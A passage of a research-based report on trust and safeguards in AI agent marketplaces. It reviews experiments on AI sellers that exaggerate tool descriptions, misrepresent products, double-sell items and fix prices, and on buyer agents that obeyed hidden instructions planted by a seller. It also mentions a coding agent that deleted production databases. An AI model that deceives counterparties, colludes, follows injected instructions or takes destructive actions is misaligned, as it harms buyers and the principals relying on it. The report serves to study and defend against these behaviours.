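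The totals also don't show that any dishonest seller lost a stake. Fourteen dishonest sales at the full $6 each come to $84, exactly the profit Lei and colleagues report from dishonest sales in the warranty market. Buyers' gains are also consistent with no stakes being lost. Perhaps dishonest sellers sold without warranties, or buyers didn't challenge them, or the totals leave out the penalties. In the first two cases, the availability of warranties and the instructions explaining them changed what sellers did, without anyone losing a stake.

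Other details of the set-up mattered at least as much. In a separate ratings-only experiment, sellers listed about 132 poor products as good in each run. In another experiment, sellers could message each other and received bad news about fees, debts or a price war. With ratings alone, they made between 7 and 10 dishonest sales a run, fewer than in the original warranty market. Adding warranties reduced this to one or none when the news was about fees or debts, but only from about 10 to 8 when it was about a price war.

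A dossier seller could offer a similar warranty that every source exists, which is cheap to check.

### One cheat with up to nine names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested a Sybil attack by a seller in a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive principal controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. Its cars were all worth $5,000, but it advertised them as better ones, using a different writing style for each name. When a name's score fell below 0.3, the principal replaced it with a new one, which started at 0.8.

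Gemini 3 Flash wrote the listings, and the buyers were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. With three fake sellers, the principal took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, although it controlled three-quarters of the sellers. Buyers avoided most of the fraud partly by cutting their purchases from about ten a round to six.

A few mistakes can still cause large losses. A buyer who pays $42,500, the lowest price for a top-grade car, and receives a car worth $5,000 loses $37,500. A genuine top-grade car is worth at most $50,000, a gain of $7,500 at that price, so the buyer needs at least five such purchases to recover the loss. With six fake sellers, Gemini buyers lost heavily overall.

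Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while fake sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently. New sellers started at 0.8, so a buyer that accepted only scores above 0.9 would have avoided most of the fakes, including new ones, but would also have turned away every honest newcomer. The high starting score also makes whitewashing very attractive, because a fake seller can raise its score by taking a new name. An operator should therefore repeat the test with a lower starting score.

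Karten and colleagues tried two ways to improve the buyers. The first was prompting them to compare the price, description and seller's score. With six fake sellers, this cut the principal's share of revenue by about 30% and brought buyers close to breaking even.

The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. They trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to spot fake sellers and buy good cars. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92% while the number of fake sellers grew from three to about seven. The trained buyer still bought from fake sellers 11% of the time.

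That improvement is modest, and the cheat was fairly simple. It sold bad cars from the start under every name, whereas a patient principal could first build a good record with honest sales. Karten and colleagues haven't tested the trained buyer against opponents that adapt to it, and they ran each version of the market only three times.

### Early offers and false credentials

A buyer agent can also go wrong when all the sellers are honest. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a market in which agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors for their customers. In one test, three identical businesses made offers, so a fair buyer would have chosen each about a third of the time.

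Every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some tests. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but even then the model accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. A seller in such a market would gain more by replying a second sooner than by improving its work. Position in the search results affected the stronger models much less, but Qwen3-4B picked the third business on the list 57% to 67% of the time.

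When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few of the businesses.

Bansal and colleagues then let one business lie in its description. It claimed awards and certificates it didn't have, invented happy customers, or warned of food poisoning at its rivals. In other versions, it hid instructions telling buyer agents to choose it.

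| Buyer model | False awards, reviews and warnings | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strongest version won 1.6 of 3 possible payments in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Won extra payments | Often won all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Won extra payments, especially with false awards and reviews | Often won all the payments |
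| Qwen3-4B | Won extra payments, especially with false awards and reviews | Often won all the payments |
| Qwen3-14B | Made too few payments to tell | Made too few payments to tell |

Resisting lies and comparing offers are separate skills. Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly every trick but was among the worst models at waiting for a second offer.

No one seems to have published a rerun of these tests with newer models, but related biases persist. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers strongly favour options listed first. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that the opening price still pulls the final price towards it when frontier models bargain. *PriceBench* (2026) treats overcoming the first-offer effect as a precondition for measuring a model's real preferences.

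Without waiting for better models, a marketplace can collect offers for ten seconds and then show the buyer all of them at once in random order. This removes the reward for being fast, though it won't make the buyer choose well.

### Claims and promises sellers can't keep

The deceptive businesses in Magentic Marketplace were following a script. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether sellers would exaggerate on their own. They ran ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram on 30 targets each and recorded what each tool returned. They then gave each tool a seller agent whose only instruction was to get the tool selected more often in the next round. The agents rewrote the tools' descriptions 19 times. The buyers, Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions.

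All five seller models ended up claiming that their tools returned data they usually didn't. Four, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, exaggerated only a little, and buyers' success rate with them never ended more than seven percentage points below where it started. Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers exaggerated much more and copied the wording of popular rivals until the descriptions looked alike. On Amazon, buyers' success rate fell from 88% or 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. Buyers chose the first tool listed 61% to 79% of the time.

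The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when their prompt included one added sentence asking them to claim only what their tools returned. But the seller's principal writes the prompt and may prefer to leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest that the platform show, next to each tool's description, what the tool has actually returned. Their market had no ratings and didn't let buyers learn from experience, so a real market might correct some of the exaggeration.

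In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) included ratings. They ran three resale markets with 100 agents each for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market, put a new model in charge of 20 agents, and ran the copies for another week under ordinary instructions, sales deadlines or orders to exploit other traders.

Although the ordinary instructions told sellers to list only what they owned, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. They made 71 such attempts in total, and adding deadlines raised this to 107. Many of these may have been bookkeeping errors. The platform didn't reserve an item when the seller accepted an offer, and an operator could prevent most double sales by reserving it then.

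The effects of orders to exploit others varied widely between models. The table gives the share of agreed sales that both sides confirmed even though the item was unavailable or worse than described.

| Seller model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13% | 16% |

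Orders to exploit raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results as if every inspection had revealed the problem and the buyer had refused the item. Earnings fell to $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under orders to exploit, so the orders added only $0.53. Inspection before payment could be a strong safeguard where a buyer can recognise a bad product on sight.

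In the three original markets, agents received 282 boasts about reputation that contradicted the platform's records. Wang and colleagues found no case in which the recipient acted on one. But every market had ratings, so the experiment didn't measure how much the ratings helped.

### Do AI sellers fix prices?

Honest work at an inflated price is also bad for buyers. Suppose two sellers can each produce a dossier for $0.60 and buyers will pay up to $1.00. If both charge $1.00 and split 100 jobs, each makes $20. A seller that cuts its price to $0.99 takes all 100 jobs and makes $39. But if its rival responds by cutting its price to cost, neither seller profits in later rounds. Undercutting is then worthwhile only if the seller values a dollar of profit in the next round at less than about 49 cents now. Agents can see and match a price within seconds, so the next round comes almost at once and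 a price cut gains very little.

Several experiments suggest that AI sellers end up charging higher prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), cited by Lei and colleagues, showed that language-model agents can coordinate and collude. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade happens when a buyer's price meets a seller's. Lei and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in which AI sellers reached prices above the competitive level with no way to communicate. Banning messages between sellers therefore wouldn't be enough to keep prices competitive.

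Later studies found similar results. Erlei and Meub describe a 2026 study by Deshpande and Jacobson that found a tendency to collude silently in markets where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Karten and colleagues report that leading models formed price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between AI-run vending businesses.

But Karten and colleagues' own price experiment had the opposite result. Five AI sellers set prices over a simulated year, and each customer bought from the cheapest of three sellers picked at random. After pushing prices below cost, 87% of Gemini 3 Flash sellers and 67% of GPT 5.4 sellers went bankrupt. The survivors then charged about three and a half times the cost. All the Sonnet 4.6 sellers stayed in business, charging roughly twice the cost. When customers could compare all five prices, more than 65% of sellers failed under every model, even when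 all five had instructions to stay above cost.

Customers in such a market get low prices at first but later face a monopoly. Karten and colleagues trained a seller to hold its price steady, and the survival rate of its untrained rivals rose from 0% to 68%. This may have overcorrected, since a seller that refuses to follow price cuts and keeps its rivals profitable is also well suited to a cartel. Their overall score for a model rewards stable prices, surviving firms and profits, but gives no direct credit for low prices. An operator should track the gap between price and cost as well as the number of sellers still trading.

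### How AI traders compare with people

Erlei and Meub used the same market as an earlier laboratory experiment with people, so they could compare AI agents with people. The figures in this table come from repeated markets. Efficiency is the gain over everyone staying out of the market, as a share of the largest possible gain.

| | People | GPT-5.1, no stated objective | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff |
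|---|---|---|---|
| Big problems given the cheap treatment | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with reputation | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| Efficiency with no rules | 13% | 47% | 50% |
| Efficiency with reputation | 14% | 78% | 19% |
| Efficiency with verifiability | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Efficiency with both | 46% | 50% | 35% |

People and AI sellers both cheat often when buyers can't check the work. Reputation reduced under-treatment by AI sellers with no stated objective about as much as it did for people. Verifiability, however, helped people but hurt the AI markets. To benefit from it, a buyer has to compare each treatment's price with its cost to the seller and work out which treatment the seller would rather give, and GPT-5.1 buyers didn't do this. A rule that works in a human marketplace like Upwork may therefore fail among AI agents.

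AI buyers also concentrated on the cheapest seller. With no rules and no stated objective, active sellers averaged 3.0 customers each, compared with 1.5 in the human market. Honest newcomers would find it even harder to get started in such a market.

Lei and colleagues cite an experiment by Mehta and others in which AI sellers faced human buyers and warranties also reduced cheating. The GPT-4o sellers in Lei and colleagues' own study resembled eBay sellers who are about to leave. When asked what they would do if the current round were the last, they chose to sell poor products every time. But the question was leading and hypothetical, and most of their sales in the actual markets were honest.

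The choice of model often mattered as much as the rules. Under the same instruction, buyers of Amazon data succeeded about 30% of the time or close to 90%, depending on which model wrote the descriptions. In most of these experiments, all the sellers used the same model, but an open marketplace will contain many. An operator testing its rules should mix models and give some sellers hostile prompts, because principals who want to cheat will write them.

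Short markets also distort the results. Trading had a known end in both tests, after ten rounds in Lei and colleagues' and after 16 in Erlei and Meub's. A good reputation is worth little near a known end, so these tests probably understate what reputation can do. The operator can fix this by giving the market a 5% chance of closing after each round. Runs then last 20 rounds on average, but a seller always has a 95% chance of needing its reputation again.

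## Choosing safeguards for a given job

Most jobs in an open agent marketplace need only one or two safeguards. ERC-8004's design calls for security in proportion to the value at risk, and Ethereum Improvement Proposals gives ordering a pizza and making a medical diagnosis as the two extremes. A buyer can work out what is proportionate in four steps:

1. **Estimate the exposure.** Add the price to the harm a bad result could do, and subtract whatever the buyer could recover. Multiply by the chance of bad work to get the expected loss.
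2. **Ask whether someone can check the result before the seller gets the money.** If so, escrow and a check may be enough.
3. **Ask whether a court could reach the seller's principal.** A named company with assets may have to pay damages. If the seller is an anonymous wallet, count legal remedies as worth nothing.
4. **Add safeguards one at a time.** Start with the one that prevents the most loss per dollar and recalculate. Stop when the next one would cost more than the loss it prevents.

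### Comparing the four kinds of evidence

| | What it shows | What it costs | How fast it reacts | How Sybils or colluders defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | How earlier customers fared | Little to read, but honest newcomers earn less | After customers have rated several bad jobs | Fake customers leave good ratings, or real sellers trade them |
| Staking | How much the seller loses if caught | Idle money and some wrongful penalties | After a dispute, which can take days | The seller bribes evaluators, or puts one stake behind many jobs |
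| Attestation | Which software ran | Suitable hardware and a small slowdown | Before payment, in under a second | A seller with access to the server forges the evidence, or a friendly examiner approves bad code |
| Audit | How the agent and its operator did under examination | Hundreds of dollars or more, shared among customers | At the next audit, perhaps months later | The seller picks a lenient auditor, or lends its certificate to other accounts |

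*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six sources of trust. Proof, Stake and Reputation largely match the first three rows. Brief, the paper's name for signed credentials, includes audit certificates. The paper adds Claim (whatever the seller says about itself) and Constraint (technical limits on what an agent can do).

One proposal sorts jobs into four tiers, on the grounds that no single source of trust is enough. Public queries need only claims and credentials. Small, reversible payments also need signed permission and a small refundable bond. High-stakes jobs need proofs or several independent validators, plus a stake or insurance matched to the worst-case loss. Critical jobs also need human approval and backup agents.

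The tiers are a useful default, but Hu and Rong did not test them, and some jobs don't fit them. For example, no proof can show that a research report is thorough, however high the stakes.

### Limiting the loss without judging the seller

**Spending caps** limit the buyer's loss even if it has misjudged the seller. The signed mandate for a purchase in Google's Agent Payments Protocol can include a cap, as Hu and Rong explain. A seller could get around a cap on each payment by charging many times. A cap on total spending with each seller prevents that, but one principal can open many seller accounts, so the buyer also needs a cap on its total daily spending.

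Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which agents start with low transaction caps and close oversight, then gain more freedom as their reputation grows. Suppose a buyer gives a new seller one job at a time, starting with a $1 cap and doubling it after every five good jobs priced at the current cap. By the time the cap reaches $64, the seller has delivered 5 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = $315 of good work. If the seller then takes $64 and delivers nothing, the buyer's loss is about a fifth of what it paid for the good work.

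This keeps the loss in proportion but doesn't deter the theft, since the seller also keeps its profits from honest sales. The buyer should count only its own purchases towards the limit, because fake customers can make any number of purchases.

Tomašev and colleagues would let agents with strong reputations work with minimal intervention, at least on routine jobs. Hu and Rong would use reputation to rank sellers for high-stakes work, but never to replace proofs. Hu and Rong's rule is safer for large jobs in an open market, where a good record may be fake and even a real one gives the seller the chance to steal more.

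**Staged payment** divides a job into parts. Suppose a $200 report costs a careful seller $150 to produce, and the buyer pays for each quarter in advance. A seller that takes the first $50 and disappears makes as much as it would by finishing the job. At the last stage, the seller still gets $50 by disappearing but earns only $12.50 by finishing. The buyer should therefore hold back the last payment until it has checked the full report.

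Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a job until someone can verify every part. That works for a task like "find twenty sources", but even if all twenty are genuine, the report can still leave out the most important source.

### A one-cent data query

The error rates and losses in this example and the next two are assumptions.

A buyer agent needs one number for a dossier it is selling for 80 cents. The query costs 1 cent, and 2% of answers are wrong. A wrong number would make the dossier worthless, so the buyer's exposure is 81 cents and its expected loss is 1.6 cents, which is more than the query costs.

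Escrow, stakes and audits are too expensive here. Tomašev and colleagues describe a floor below which negotiation and verification can cost more than the task is worth. The buyer can instead buy an answer to the same query from a second seller, and from a third if the first two disagree. If errors are independent, this costs about 1.04 cents more and cuts the expected loss to at most 0.1 cents, so the buyer saves about half a cent per query.

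The second answer is not worth buying if more than about a third of errors come from a data source both sellers use. It is worthless if one principal owns both sellers and gives the same answer twice. If a wrong number would cost the buyer only the one-cent fee, the buyer should buy one answer and accept the risk.

A large number of queries is a bigger danger than any single error. A software fault that sent 100,000 queries at $0.01 each would cost $1,000, so the buyer should also set a daily spending cap of perhaps $5.

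### A $200 research task

Ten percent of the sellers the buyer is considering would deliver a bad report, which would lead the buyer to make a $1,000 mistake. The buyer's exposure is $1,200, so its expected loss is $120.

A fifth of the claims in a bad report are invented. A check costs $2 and always detects an invented claim. The first random check has a 20% chance of exposing a bad report, so it prevents $24 of expected loss. Each later check prevents less, because it is more likely that an earlier one has already exposed the report. The twelfth prevents $2.06 but the thirteenth only $1.65, so the buyer should stop at twelve.

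| Safeguard | Cost | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve checks, with payment in escrow | $24 plus any escrow fee | $112 |
| Twelve checks after paying up front | $24 | $93 |
| A second report from another seller | $200 | At most $120 |
| A private audit with 299 test reports | About $60,000 | At most $120 |

The best choice is escrow with twelve checks, which catches 93% of bad reports. A stake would add little. If a bad report costs the seller $12.50 to produce, cheating earns it about $1 on average, compared with $50 for honest work.

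If only 1% of sellers were bad, one check would be enough. If the buyer planned to risk $50,000 on the report, a second report from a seller using a different model would be worth $200. If the report were mostly opinions that nobody could check, the buyer would do better to pay in stages and hire a seller it had used before or a company it could sue.

### A $15,000 code audit

The buyer wants an agent to audit a financial program that will hold $2 million. The program has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker take everything. A careful auditor finds such a flaw 80% of the time and a sloppy one 20% of the time, and 10% of auditors are sloppy.

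The exposure is $2,015,000, nearly all of it unrelated to the fee. Expected theft is $100,000 without an audit, $20,000 after a careful audit and $80,000 after a sloppy one. The 10% chance of hiring a sloppy auditor costs the buyer $6,000 in expected theft and $1,500 in wasted fees.

Hu and Rong's high-stakes tier would call for a stake or insurance of about $2 million. No seller would put up a stake that large for a $15,000 job, so the buyer needs other safeguards:

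- **Planted flaws.** For $1,000, an engineer hides ten known flaws in the copy that the seller receives. The buyer releases the fee from escrow only if the seller finds at least six. A careful auditor passes 97% of the time and a sloppy one less than 1%. The seller must not have a clean copy to compare.
- **A known company.** An auditor could report every planted flaw, keep quiet about a real one and steal the money later. Only a principal with a lot to lose in court, or in future business, has a strong reason not to.
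- **A deposit limit.** If the program accepts only $200,000 at first, the expected theft after a careful audit falls from $20,000 to $2,000 while the limit lasts. The cost is the business that the program turns away.

A second audit would cost $15,000 and prevent $16,000 of expected theft, but only if the two auditors' mistakes were independent. If the auditors shared half of their blind spots, the second audit would prevent only $8,000 and wouldn't be worthwhile until the program held $3.75 million. Attestation could help by showing that the second auditor ran a different model.

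If the program held only $50,000, even a careful audit would prevent just $2,000 of expected theft, so the buyer shouldn't pay $15,000 for one.

### When the marketplace guarantees a refund

A guarantee lets a buyer deal with a stranger by relying on the marketplace's promise. eBay introduced one on top of its existing badges for reputable sellers. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui and others, 2016) found that the guarantee reduced the extra amount buyers paid for a badge, as one would expect if they had less to fear from sellers without one. Sellers' quality rose and low-quality sellers left faster. The guarantee raised total welfare by an estimated 2.9%.

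Cai, Jin and two co-authors found less favourable results in early data from Eachnet, a Chinese equivalent of eBay. Stronger buyer protection coincided with worse evaluations of sellers and slower market growth. In their model, protection can attract dishonest sellers and encourage them to cheat more. They suggest that protecting buyers may fail unless sellers also have a reason to behave better.

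Agent marketplaces also face fake buyers. A principal that controls both a buyer account and a seller account could pay itself $100, claim that the work was bad, and collect a $100 refund from the marketplace while keeping the original payment. The marketplace can prevent this by holding the seller's payment until the claim period ends, or by recovering refunds from the seller's stake.

### What law and insurers offered in 2026

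A principal can be liable for what its agent promises. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a discount that its chatbot invented (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*). But if bringing a claim costs $500, nobody will sue over a $200 report. The parties may also disagree about who caused the loss. A business might blame the system's developer, who could reply that the customer set it up wrongly (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

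EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software and AI regardless of fault, according to Inside Privacy, and Reed Smith adds that companies can't exclude this liability by contract. But the directive compensates individuals, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data. A company that lost money on a bad report would normally have to sue for breach of contract.

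Insurance was patchy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Munich Re emphasised models that perform badly or get worse over time, and Armilla focused on made-up output and broader AI liability. These findings reflect what insurers say in public, not what they would pay on a claim. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Munich Re's HSB division also launched liability cover for small and medium businesses.

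Those policies mostly protect the company that runs the agent. A customer whose AI tool fails to work as promised is "largely on [their] own today", according to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?*. Leung and colleagues also say that one condition for insuring a risk is that it involves no intentional acts. So a seller's policy may pay for an honest mistake but not for deliberate cheating, which a stake can cover.

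Other insurers were withdrawing cover for AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover harms such as injury and property damage. Insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses, but nobody yet knew how many would. A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley matters more for a code audit because it applies to policies that cover professional mistakes. The buyer should ask to see the auditor's policy and check for a similar clause.

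Carrier Management (2026) reports that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. Their policies usually assume a security breach, but an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS Software in April 2026, a kind of loss that may involve no hacker.

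Insurers also worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls existing coverage for agents "not fit for purpose". It argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and pricing.

### Should the market have a gatekeeper?

Most of the safeguards in this section are easier to run with a central operator, which can check each principal once, assign auditors, hold payments, fund refunds, and ban a cheat under every name it knows about. Fisher and McCormack (2026), who head a ledger company and the American Arbitration Association, argue that agent commerce lacks the trust infrastructure that has supported markets for centuries. A central operator could supply much of that infrastructure, and buyers would have to judge one operator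 instead of thousands of sellers.

Critics usually reply that this assumes the buyer already has an operator it can trust. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) raises this objection to SAGA, a system in which a central provider enforces the rules for agents. It accepts that SAGA is strong within a single organisation's domain, but an open network has no such provider. Hu and Rong add that approved lists slow newcomers and may concentrate power in the platform. A gatekeeper that earns commission also has a reason to admit profitable cheats. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries will scale, and prefer decentralised hubs where agents bid for work.

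Decentralised hubs don't solve the identity problem, because a marketplace can't reliably count the principals behind its accounts without some trusted authority. Research on alternatives includes a programme on secure coordination between agents at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's director discusses it in Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026).

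A marketplace could instead vet sellers according to the size of the job. If vetting costs a seller $50 and sellers keep a quarter of their price as profit, a seller of one-cent queries would need 20,000 sales to recover the fee, while a seller of $200 reports would need one. The marketplace could therefore let anyone sell small jobs under a strict cap and require a verified principal for larger ones. It could also accept checks from several competing verifiers, so that no single company decides who gets to sell.
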